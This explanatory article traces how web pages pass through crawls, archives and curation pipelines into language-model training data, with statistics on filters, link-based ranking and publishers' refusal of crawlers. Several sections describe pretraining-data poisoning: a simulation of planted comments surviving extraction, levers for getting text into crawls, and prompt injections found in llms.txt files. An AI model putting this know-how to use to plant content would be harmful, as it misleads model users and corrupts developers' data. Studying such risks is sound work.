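# How Web Archives and Crawls Can Be Manipulated to Shape What AI Models Learn

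## How a web page becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a document. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and then teach it to follow instructions. In the corpora whose makers publish the details, most of the text comes from the web. The training program uses stored copies of web pages rather than the live sites. Other organisations made these copies, often years earlier, and several groups may since have filtered, cut and republished them. A person who changes the copies, or changes a page before anyone copies it, may therefore change what later models learn.

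Whether a change to a web page reaches a model depends on the steps between them, which this section illustrates with an invented news article. In March 2021 a regional newspaper, the *Aldmere Courier*, publishes a 600-word article reporting that a local dye works leaked solvent into the river and that its managers kept silent for a month. The web page contains the article, a menu, several advertisements and a box for readers' comments.

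### The crawler's visit

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and saves copies of them. The most important crawler for open training data belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. About once a month, Common Crawl publishes a dated collection called a crawl release, which typically holds more than two billion pages and is free for anyone to download. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026) reports that the June release, CC-MAIN-2026-25, holds 2.10 billion pages fetched between 2 and 18 June. Commercial developers use the data too, and an investigation in *The Atlantic* named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl disputes several of the investigation's claims, including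 that it lied to publishers, but it describes its own data as one of the most widely used sources for training language models.

Before requesting the article, a crawler can check the *Courier*'s robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit the site, but it can also ignore the list. When the crawler requests the page, the server returns its source code. A browser would then run the scripts in that code, which fetch further material, but Common Crawl stores the code before any script runs. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that slots for automatically placed advertisements were empty in the stored pages, whereas readers' comments generally appeared as ordinary text. The dye works could therefore buy every such slot on the *Courier*'s page without adding any text to the crawl, but a reader's comment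 on the page could be included.

The copy goes into a WARC file, the standard container in which archives and crawls store a web server's exact response. Common Crawl adopted the format in the summer of 2013, according to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). Common Crawl's *Get Started* shows a real record for Wikipedia's article on Saturn. The record opens with the time of the visit (30 November 2024, 14:52:51 UTC), the page's address, the server's IP address and a digest, which is a short code computed from the content that will almost certainly differ if the content changes. The server's full reply follows. A header in the reply gives its age as 13,160 seconds, so the copy was already more than three and a half hours old when the crawler received it. Common Crawl also truncates very long pages, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since.

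The time in the record shows only when the page was downloaded. *DHPLT* (2026), which describes dated text collections for studying how word meanings change, notes that a page published in 2024 may contain text from 2001. The record for the *Courier*'s article would therefore prove at most that the text existed by a certain day in 2021.

### Extraction, filters and duplicates

Data curation is the extraction, filtering and deduplication that turn raw crawl data into a corpus. Common Crawl provides text that has already been extracted, in plain-text files known as WET files. For June 2026 these take up 5.69 TiB in compressed form, against 82.68 TiB of WARC files. The extraction is crude, and the plain-text version of the Saturn page begins with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and a list of links. Many developers accept this because WET files need far less computing, according to *Tahakom LLM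 Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an account of building an Arabic model. Others start from the WARC files and run their own extractor, a program that tries to separate the main text from menus and footers. *FLUX* (2026) takes this approach to keep control over what the extractor retains. In its comparison of extractors on 10,000 WARC files, the widely used Trafilatura yielded less text than Resiliparse. The choice of extractor therefore partly determines whether the comments under the *Courier*'s article reach a corpus.

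*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the most complete public account of the later steps. It describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models' developers started from 104 crawl releases, with a cutoff at the end of 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from 104 crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for address, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
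| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty captured documents reaches the final mix, but the loss of distinct text is smaller than this suggests because the same pages recur from release to release. The last step in the table uses a classifier to score each page for quality. The developers trained it to favour text resembling explanatory answers and conversations with chatbots over ordinary web text, and they let high-scoring pages occur more than once in the mix. To get through, the *Courier*'s report would have to be in English, of normal length, free of spam phrases and reasonably similar to the classifier's favoured examples, but no step in the pipeline checks whether it is true.

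Graf and colleagues measured how often planted comments survive this process. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from one crawl release. They replaced existing comments in stored copies with their own text, without posting on real sites, and ran the standard tools. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that then entered the filters passed. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment could reach the training data from about 0.13% of all pages in the crawl. This estimate comes from a simulation with a single pipeline, that of *Olmo 3*, and other developers' filters may be stricter or laxer. Genuine comments passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, a difference the researchers did not find significant. The filters removed most comment pages in general and showed no particular ability to catch planted ones.

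The remaining text goes to the training program as a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3*'s main training stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl pages. The program slightly adjusts the model's numerical parameters for each passage. The finished model does not store the article as a file that someone could find and delete, so undoing the influence of bad data may mean training again from scratch.

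### Archives for readers and crawls for bulk use

Users of Common Crawl download some of the 100,000 WARC files in a release and process them by machine rather than browsing them page by page. A web archive in the usual sense is a service that stores dated copies of pages for people to consult. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, with material going back to 1996. A reader enters an address, chooses a date and sees a snapshot, a copy of the page as it stood at that moment. The service rebuilds the page in the browser from stored files, a process known as replay, and the result can look different from the original. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, describes the service as "built for human readers" in the Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, and cites rate limits and monitoring as safeguards against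 mass copying.

Web archives and Common Crawl both use the WARC format, and an archive's raw files can go through the same curation as Common Crawl's. At least one large project has done this openly. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, built from 3.3 petabytes of Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020 and 57 Common Crawl releases. This seems to be rare. The paper on the previous version, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2025), described that corpus as the only large text collection drawn from the Internet Archive, apart from its own predecessor.

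Many publishers suspect that AI companies also scrape snapshots from the Wayback Machine itself, but the evidence is thin. None of the publishers that the journalism site Nieman Lab interviewed could name a company that had done this to them. The Internet Archive has an interest in repeating that finding, but Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the *Guardian*, which has restricted the archive's access, had no documented case either. Commercial developers rarely publish a full list of their sources, so the lack of a known case does not rule out such scraping.

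### Adding, altering, withholding and deleting

Four operations can change what the record contains, and they act at different points on the path.

Adding means putting new text where a crawler will find it, whether on a new site, on a new page or in a comment under someone else's article. The text must be in place before the crawler visits, and it must then get through extraction and filtering like any other text. Researchers call this poisoning when the purpose is to change how the trained model behaves.

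Altering means changing text that already exists. The *Courier* might soften a paragraph in 2022 after a letter from the dye works' lawyers. If the crawler has captured both versions, which of them stays in the training data depends on the rules for removing duplicates. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-duplicates, which here would be the softened version. *CORTEX* (2026) keeps the earliest copy, but it removes only identical texts within a single crawl release, so both versions would remain. Oepen and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all their crawls for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computing, so an English article could also survive in two versions. None of these teams chose its rule with rewritten news in mind. Someone can also alter text after capture, by changing the stored file or what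 an archive displays on replay.

Withholding means preventing a page from being copied or keeping an existing copy from users. A site owner's refusal to have pages crawled, archived or used for training is called an opt-out. Withholding mostly happens when a crawler visits, through robots.txt or a server that refuses the connection. It can also happen later. For example, the *Guardian* has had its article pages filtered out of the Wayback Machine's URL search and has excluded itself from the archive's APIs.

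Deletion removes something that was there before, and its effect depends on where it happens. If the *Courier* takes its article down before any crawler visits, no copy will exist, but taking it down a week after the visit leaves the crawl release unchanged. Someone would then have to remove the stored text from the release, the archive or the corpus. Outsiders cannot always tell deletion from withholding. Address searches for the *Des Moines Register*, an American newspaper, bring up a notice that the Wayback Machine has excluded the page, but a reader cannot tell from the notice whether the archive has erased its copies or only stopped showing them.

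### Who might act, and why

Graf and colleagues distinguish two aims that a hostile party might have. One is to reach the model's users by getting the model to repeat a claim, a story or a recommendation. The other is to damage the model, so that it produces harmful material or answers questions on some topic with nonsense. A state could pursue either aim with means that others lack. It can publish in volume through its own media and order sites within its jurisdiction to take pages down.

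Companies and individuals with a reputation to protect have a narrower interest in how a model describes them. The dye works would want the training data to contain fewer copies of the *Courier*'s report and more of its own press release. Seeking a place in training data is not deceptive in itself. Common Crawl's blog has told businesses that their content needs to be in training data for them to stay discoverable, and it offers a free guide to remaining visible in the crawl. It is hard to draw a line between following such advice and publishing thousands of pages that no person is expected to read.

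Pranksters can manipulate a page without having any stake in its subject. Sites publish llms.txt files for language models to use, and Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of them from its July 2026 release. It found that a few contained prompt injections, which are passages written to override a model's instructions. Nobody can tell from such a passage alone whether its writer meant it as a joke, a test or an attack. Unlike everyone else, archive operators can change or remove a stored copy without touching the live page, and often no second copy exists for readers to compare with the archive's.

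Some publishers also block archives to control the use of their work. The *New York Times* blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers, citing unauthorised access by AI companies. By June 2026 more than 340 local news outlets had restricted the archive, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF warned in March 2026 that such blocking could destroy decades of documentation over a fight that libraries did not start. Nothing suggests that these publishers want to falsify the record. The gap they leave in it is a side effect, as is the loss of every non-English page at *Olmo 3*'s language filter.

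Deliberate manipulation and unintended side effects can nevertheless leave the same gap in a corpus. Suppose the *Courier*'s report is missing. The dye works may have pressed for its removal, or the newspaper's owner may have blocked all crawlers to sell licences. Either way, the dye works' press release may be the only account of the leak that a model learns from. The distinction matters for judging the people involved and choosing a remedy, but making it requires evidence about motives, which the corpus does not contain.

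### Old copies in new models

Developers rarely collect web text from scratch. For many of the older releases, *Olmo 3*'s developers reused text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted. They published their report in December 2025 but used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. When Oepen and colleagues released their corpus, its oldest crawls were 13 years old.

*MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026), a paper on language models for phones and similar devices, lists the web portion of *Olmo 3*'s corpus, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu among its sources. All three derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates cut the pool by 11.6%, mostly because the three had pages in common. A capture of the *Courier*'s article from April 2021 could pass through two of these corpora and into a model more than five years later, without any crawler returning to the newspaper's site.

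A correction that the *Courier* printed in 2022 would not change that capture. Removing the page from the 2021 crawl release would not by itself remove the text from DCLM and the corpora built on it, which hold it separately, or from copies that people have already downloaded. This persistence protects a planted falsehood as much as an accurate report that the dye works' lawyers might want removed.

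## What Common Crawl contains and how its pages are chosen

The *Courier*'s article can enter a crawl release only if Common Crawl's crawler requests it, and the crawler never requests most of the web. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), the slides of a lecture by one of the organisation's engineers, reports that the links in a single monthly crawl lead to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawl held about three billion pages at the time. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, quotes the main crawl engineer's estimate that the archive's share of all addresses is "very, very small". When Allison (2025) asked for a percentage on Common Crawl's mailing list, in *CC as % of the web?*, one reply said it was zero to quite a few decimal places, because the open web no longer has bounds.

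### From known addresses to a fetch list

Common Crawl keeps a database of addresses and records what happened when the crawler last tried each one. In early 2023 it held about 25 billion addresses. According to Nagel's slides, before each crawl the engineers add about four billion links sampled from the preceding crawl and about four billion addresses sampled from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. They get another 1.5 billion from a preliminary crawl that starts from the home pages of 40 million sites and follows links outwards for a day.

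A program selects about four billion addresses from this pool, spread across 45 million domains. A domain is a registered name such as wikipedia.org, and a host is one of the names under it, such as en.wikipedia.org. Fetching takes two weeks, and in 2023 about three billion requests succeeded. The others failed because of server errors, robots.txt refusals or network faults, or because the crawler's own cheap rented machines broke down.

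In reply to *List of 1,000 websites*, a mailing-list question (Julius, 2022), Nagel described Common Crawl's sampling as partly random and partly based on links, with higher-ranked sites allowed to contribute more pages. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. After the crawler captures the *Courier*'s article, the article may therefore be missing from the next several releases, so its absence from any one of them is not evidence that somebody removed it.

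### Ranking sites by links

Since 2017 the crawler has ranked domains mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from all the others. For a site v it is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u,v), summed over every other site u,

where d(u,v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A site with no route to v adds nothing. Common Crawl's page on the ranks does not state which way the links run. Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, the Milan computer scientists whose definition it follows, count routes into the site. If routes out of it counted, any site could raise its own score by linking to popular ones.

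Suppose the web had five sites and four links. A gardening blog links to the Aldmere town council, the council and a national newspaper both link to the *Courier*, and the *Courier*'s report links to the dye works.

| Site | Routes into it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Courier* | Council (1 link), national newspaper (1), blog (2) | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.50 |
| Dye works | *Courier* (1), council (2), national newspaper (2), blog (3) | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.33 |
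| Town council | Blog (1) | 1.00 |
| National newspaper | None | 0 |
| Blog | None | 0 |

The measure doesn't account for why one site links to another. The dye works gets its whole score from an article that accuses it of poisoning a river. Common Crawl's graph also includes links to images, fonts and code libraries, so a company that hosts a popular font can rank high even if few people read its pages.

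Google's founders devised the older alternative, PageRank, which gives a site a share of the score of each site that links to it: PR(v) = Σ PR(u)/L(u), where L(u) is the number of links leaving u. Common Crawl publishes both ranks but considers PageRank easier to manipulate with link farms, groups of sites that exist only to link to one another.

The size of the graph shows why. According to Common Crawl, the version for May to July 2026 has 118.0 million domains, of which 30.0 million form a core whose members can all reach one another. Suppose the dye works is five links away from every site in the core. The core then contributes 30 million × 1/5, or 6 million points, to its score. A thousand new sites that link straight to the dye works add one point each, an increase of about one part in 6,000. A single link from a site that is three links away from every core site shortens each route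 to four links and adds 1.5 million points. The protection is weakest for sites that the core cannot reach, because their scores are close to zero and a thousand artificial links would account for most of the total.

### Budgets, pauses and size limits

A domain's rank determines its budget, the number of addresses the crawler may take from it. Under the limits Nagel reported for 2022, the top domains could supply up to 35 million addresses, with at most 150,000 from any one host. A domain that ranked below 64 million, or that the crawler had never seen, could supply at most 1,000. Budgets for the domains in between were set on a logarithmic scale. To choose among a site's pages, the software passes the domain's score down to them, using either the number of links to each page or a method that passes part of each page's score to the pages it links to.

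Common Crawl's politeness rule also limits how much it can collect from a site. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so it can make at most about 242,000 requests to each host in 14 days. The crawl therefore never captures large sites in full, and Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. In the release for December 2025, Blogspot supplied 19.4 million pages (0.89% of the total), Wikipedia 4.3 million (0.20%), Harvard University 248,275, and the clothing retailer Shein 243,778.

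The limit on file size, which rose from 1 MiB to 5 MiB in March 2025, matters less. The average page on a .com address was about 153 KiB in Nagel's figures, far below even the old limit. But the limit applies to a page's entire source code, and any excess is cut from the end. On a very long page, readers' comments are usually cut first, so the higher limit has allowed more of them into the crawl.

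### The size and languages of a release

Common Crawl's August 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, or 360 TiB uncompressed (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl uses a program to detect the main language of each HTML page. The table compares languages' shares of the March 2026 release (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026, *M-GATE*) with their shares of the world's speakers (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026).

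| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 18.5% |
| German | 5.98% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 6.8% |
| French | 4.61% | 3.8% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 4.1% |

At the low end, Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001% of pages. In a release of 1.97 billion pages, that is roughly 2,000 pages per language, a number one determined publisher could match.

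Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and Nagel's slides list some technical causes. The crawler requests English from servers, so a multilingual site may return its English version. It also runs from a data centre in Virginia, which favours nearby servers. A page on a .us address took about 0.9 seconds to fetch, and one on a Vietnamese address took nearly two seconds. But the web itself also leans towards English. W3Techs, which surveys web technology, reported that 49.6% of websites were in English in July 2026, while 40.58% of pages in the July crawl release were in English, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*. Because one figure counts sites and the other counts pages, they cannot show that the crawl has less English than the web, but they do not support the idea that the crawler causes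 most of the imbalance.

The English share has fallen from 46.6% in 2022. Volunteers can hardly account for much of this decline. Common Crawl engineer Thom Vaughan reported that 67 people had contributed just over 4,700 addresses in other languages to the list from which crawls start.

Models tend to handle a language better when it makes up more of the crawl. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English texts into 29 languages and back, and compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. Some of that correlation probably reflects money and attention, since the languages with many web pages are also the ones developers test most.

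### What audits of the contents have found

The best-known early audit is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examined C4, a corpus that Google made from the English pages of the April 2019 crawl release. It found that Google's patent database supplied more text than any other site, ahead of Wikipedia. Some of the patents were machine translations. The *New York Times* and other large newspapers also ranked high. In a sample of pages, about half were hosted in the United States, and India, despite its many millions of English speakers, hosted 3.4% as many as the United States. The true gap is probably smaller, since an Indian blogger may well use an American host.

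Baack studied the organisation behind Common Crawl, using staff interviews and documents. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl. Baack argued that a crawler guided by links tends to miss communities that few sites link to, and that developers were treating the crawl as a copy of the whole web.

Both studies are now partly out of date. Developers have moved from using single releases to using nearly all of them. FineWeb, which Hugging Face published in 2024, drew on 96 releases, and Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*, drew on 104. Many of the newspapers that ranked near the top of C4 now refuse crawlers. Auditors have begun to examine who is behind the text as well as which site it came from. For example, state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, FineWeb's counterpart for other languages, according to *The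 World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

The largest change since C4 is the addition of text written by language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran two detection programs on the English pages and one on the rest. They corrected the results for detection errors, using error rates estimated from texts of known origin and from crawls before 2022, when there was little AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

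The 24% figure counts pages that AI only partly revised as well as pages it wrote entirely, so models may have written much less than 24% of the words. The estimate for other languages depends on a single detector. Still, the differences between sites are large enough that some error would not erase them. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central, which consists mostly of small-business and personal sites. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, length and type of address. The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of the pages studied and account for 78.8% of the growth. Common Crawl's ranking gives well-linked sites larger crawl budgets, so it keeps out some machine-written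 text, although it wasn't designed to.

### Old text in new releases

The August 2026 release contains 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. In the June release, 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages came from new addresses. Return visits made up about 67% of the August release and 77% of the June one. By early 2023, Common Crawl had made 240 billion captures of 70 billion addresses, an average of more than three per address.

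The crawler can find new text on a page it has fetched before and old text on a page it is fetching for the first time. Nagel's slides reproduce a record of a research group's home page that the crawler fetched on 9 December 2022 but that, according to the server, had last changed on 12 January 2021. For C4, Dodge and colleagues estimated the ages of a million pages by looking up when the Internet Archive had first captured each one. They dated 92% to the decade before the crawl and the rest earlier, some of it to 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

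Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that this affects what models learn. Developers usually state a cutoff, the date of the latest training data. The researchers instead measured an effective cutoff for particular sources. They tested how well a model predicted the wording of monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles over several years, and took the month it predicted best as the effective cutoff. This often differed from the stated date, and when the researchers examined open corpora, the evidence pointed to two causes. New crawl releases contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Deduplication also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the current one. When a contested fact is corrected, copies of the error can therefore remain in the training data and outweigh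 the correction.

Later corpora have partly addressed this. *Olmo 3* keeps the latest version among near-duplicates, which should reduce the weight of old versions, but this doesn't help when the most recent capture is an outdated copy on another site. The AI-text figures show the same lag. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI-generated share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share kept rising in the crawl, which mixes new pages with old ones.

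Common Crawl's engineers have started to measure this turnover. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) proposes estimating a crawl's coverage from how many of its pages reappear in later crawls. In the simplest model, each crawl captures a random fraction c of the pages that exist, and a fraction α of pages survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's pages that reappears k crawls later is then c × α^k. If 45% reappear after one crawl and 40.5% after two, α is 40.5/45 = 0.9 and c is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Real crawls are less regular, and when three of the engineers applied two versions of the calculation to Common Crawl's domains from 2020 to 2025, the results disagreed. They could largely reconcile the results by assuming a persistent core of domains and others that come and go. A site in the core gets another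 chance to enter the training data with almost every release.

### Whose writing the filters remove

C4's makers discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 discarded pages by content and found that the mainly sexual groups made up only 31% of the sample. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people, though many of these pages were neither sexual nor offensive. The researchers also estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model and found that the filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White American English. Automatic dialect labels are rough, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

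Most developers now rely on classifiers that score a page's quality, and these classifiers have biases. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not track factual accuracy. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten filters on 10.3 million pages in which site owners describe themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by subject, and language filters missed English from some parts of the world.

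The classifiers have since become stricter. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face kept only pages that a classifier rated as educational, which removed about 92% of FineWeb. Audits of whose writing gets filtered out mostly cover older filters, and the newer ones may treat the same writers better or worse. In the *Courier*'s case, a page of questions and answers from the dye works' press office would plausibly score higher than an angry comment in local dialect, because it is closer to the explanatory text that *Olmo 3*'s classifier scores highly.

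Some languages lose share in the same way after the crawl. English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and Chinese for 5.6%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that on Hugging Face's data-sharing site, purely English datasets make up 57.4% of the volume and purely Chinese ones 1.0%. Multilingual collections make up a further 35%, which narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

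### Getting in, and keeping a rival out

Common Crawl reports that search marketers already follow its ranks, and they can infer roughly what to aim for from the selection rules. A link from a well-connected site helps more than thousands from obscure ones. Nobody can ensure that a particular page enters a particular release, but this matters less when a corpus combines many releases. If a page had an independent one in five chance of capture in each release, it would have a 93% chance of being captured at least once in 12 releases. In practice, captures are not independent across releases. Sites in the persistent core do better than this, and those in the shell do worse.

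Publishing many pages across many domains can partly make up for low rank. In October 2017, the crawler captured 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from a cluster of spam sites spanning 70,000 domains. Common Crawl then limited the number of subdomains it would visit on each domain and began to look for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. It does not try to remove all spam, which Nagel's slides describe as part of the web. The limits make bulk publishing more expensive, since a new domain gets a budget of about a thousand pages, but someone who can pay for many domains can still put a lot of text into a release, though later curation may remove it.

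The same rules are of little use to someone who wants to keep a competitor or a critic out of the crawl. Links can only add to a site's harmonic centrality score, so a hostile party can't use them to lower it. Each domain also has its own budget, so flooding the crawl with other pages displaces very little of any one site. If the *Courier* went offline during the two weeks of fetching, the crawl would miss some of its pages, but the crawler would probably be back the next month. The dye works would do better to press the newspaper to block crawlers or take the article down, or to ask Common Crawl to remove its copy.

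## Sites that refuse crawlers and archives

The easiest way for the *Courier*'s owner to keep crawlers out is to add a few lines to the site's robots.txt. The convention dates from 1994, and a formal standard published in 2022, RFC 9309, specifies how crawlers should read the file. The file consists of groups of rules, each beginning with a crawler's name or with an asterisk, which covers every crawler without its own group. A crawler with its own group ignores the rules under the asterisk, so an owner can easily leave a gap by accident. If the *Courier* disallows the whole site under the asterisk but keeps an old entry for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, that disallows only one folder, the file permits CCBot to collect the rest of the site.

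### What each kind of refusal can stop

robots.txt is only a request. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, quote the standard's own warning that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The large AI companies now use separate names for separate jobs. OpenAI collects training data as GPTBot, indexes pages for search as OAI-SearchBot and fetches single pages for users as ChatGPT-User, so a site can refuse training and still appear in AI search. Google-Extended is a different kind of name. A site that lists it asks Google to limit how its generative models use the text, but Google's search crawler copies the pages as before. For open corpora, the name that matters most is CCBot.

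*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two research groups that found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Other crawlers are less reliable, and one of the groups found that compliance falls as the rules get stricter. In June 2024, journalists reported that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that a month later, 26 sites that had given Perplexity's crawler partial access banned it completely. A crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore a complete ban too. Even when crawlers obey the file, a site's text may still enter the training data through a chat. This can happen if the site bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages during chats, and the chatbot's developer trains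 on users' conversations.

A server can enforce a refusal by not sending the page. It can block visitors by the name they give, which fails if a crawler gives a false one, or by network address, which requires knowing the addresses a company uses. These blocks may also shut out the same company's search crawler. Hosting and security companies can refuse crawlers on their customers' behalf. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly added sites unless the owner chose otherwise. It also writes part of some customers' robots.txt files, so an outsider who reads such a file cannot tell whether the site's owner made any decision.

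A paywall stops a crawler only if the server withholds the text. Some sites send the whole article and then hide it with a script, so Common Crawl, which doesn't run scripts, receives all of it. The *Financial Times* blocks any bot that tries to collect its paywalled text, including the Internet Archive's, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. Terms of service can set conditions that robots.txt can't express, such as permission for research but not for commercial use. Most crawlers ignore these terms, so they are binding only as far as a court will enforce them.

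Several proposals would make such conditions machine-readable. Cloudflare's Content-Signal is a line in robots.txt that gives separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of 569 startups' sites in October 2026. An older proposal, a "noai" tag in a page's code, appeared on fewer than 0.2% of the sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for consent and payment, on the grounds that robots.txt is being used as a licensing system although it only signals preferences.

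Publishers and their opponents also disagree about standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which published RFC 9309. In June 2026 Tori Noble, a lawyer at EFF, which campaigns for open access, argued on Techdirt that some companies were trying to write their business models into those standards. Noble listed investigative journalism and the Internet Archive among the things automated access makes possible.

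### How refusal has grown

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the usual baseline, examined about 14,000 domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the corpora's largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of the domains that all three share. The study used the Wayback Machine to check each site's robots.txt and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a domain's text as restricted if the site's robots.txt completely barred at least one of several organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

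By this measure, robots.txt restricted about 1% of the text in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. It rose most for news sites, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4, far more than robots.txt did.

The robots.txt figures overstate what Common Crawl lost, because a newspaper that barred only OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, counted as restricted even though Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, could still copy it. Sites holding 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources barred OpenAI, while sites holding 13.3% barred Common Crawl. The refusals also applied only to later visits, so C4's text from 2019 remained in place.

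Later studies count sites rather than text, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In September 2025, 9.5% of the million most-visited websites blocked CCBot and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. But 4.0% also blocked Google's search crawler, so some of these sites probably block crawlers in general. Among the thousand most-visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

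Refusal is much more common among news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites barring CCBot rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 48.3% in May 2025. The share barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to 50% in the first four months, then to nearly 60% over the next 16.

The newest count, from 7 October 2026, covers companies that want customers to find them. Mehri and colleagues sampled startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator and found that 18 of 569 (3.2%) barred at least one training crawler and 13 barred CCBot. About 82% did not name a single AI crawler. The result cannot be extended to the whole web because the sample includes only this kind of company, and the researchers themselves run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similarly low rate among shopping sites,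 4.0% of which barred GPTBot. Sites like these, which use text to sell something else, refuse crawlers much less often than sites that sell their text.

### Publishers against the Internet Archive

A rule against GPTBot on the *Courier*'s site does not cover copies in the Wayback Machine, because a crawler that visits the archive reads the archive's robots.txt. The developer Nick Heer pointed this out in remarks that Nieman Lab reprinted. Some publishers have responded by refusing the archive access to their sites.

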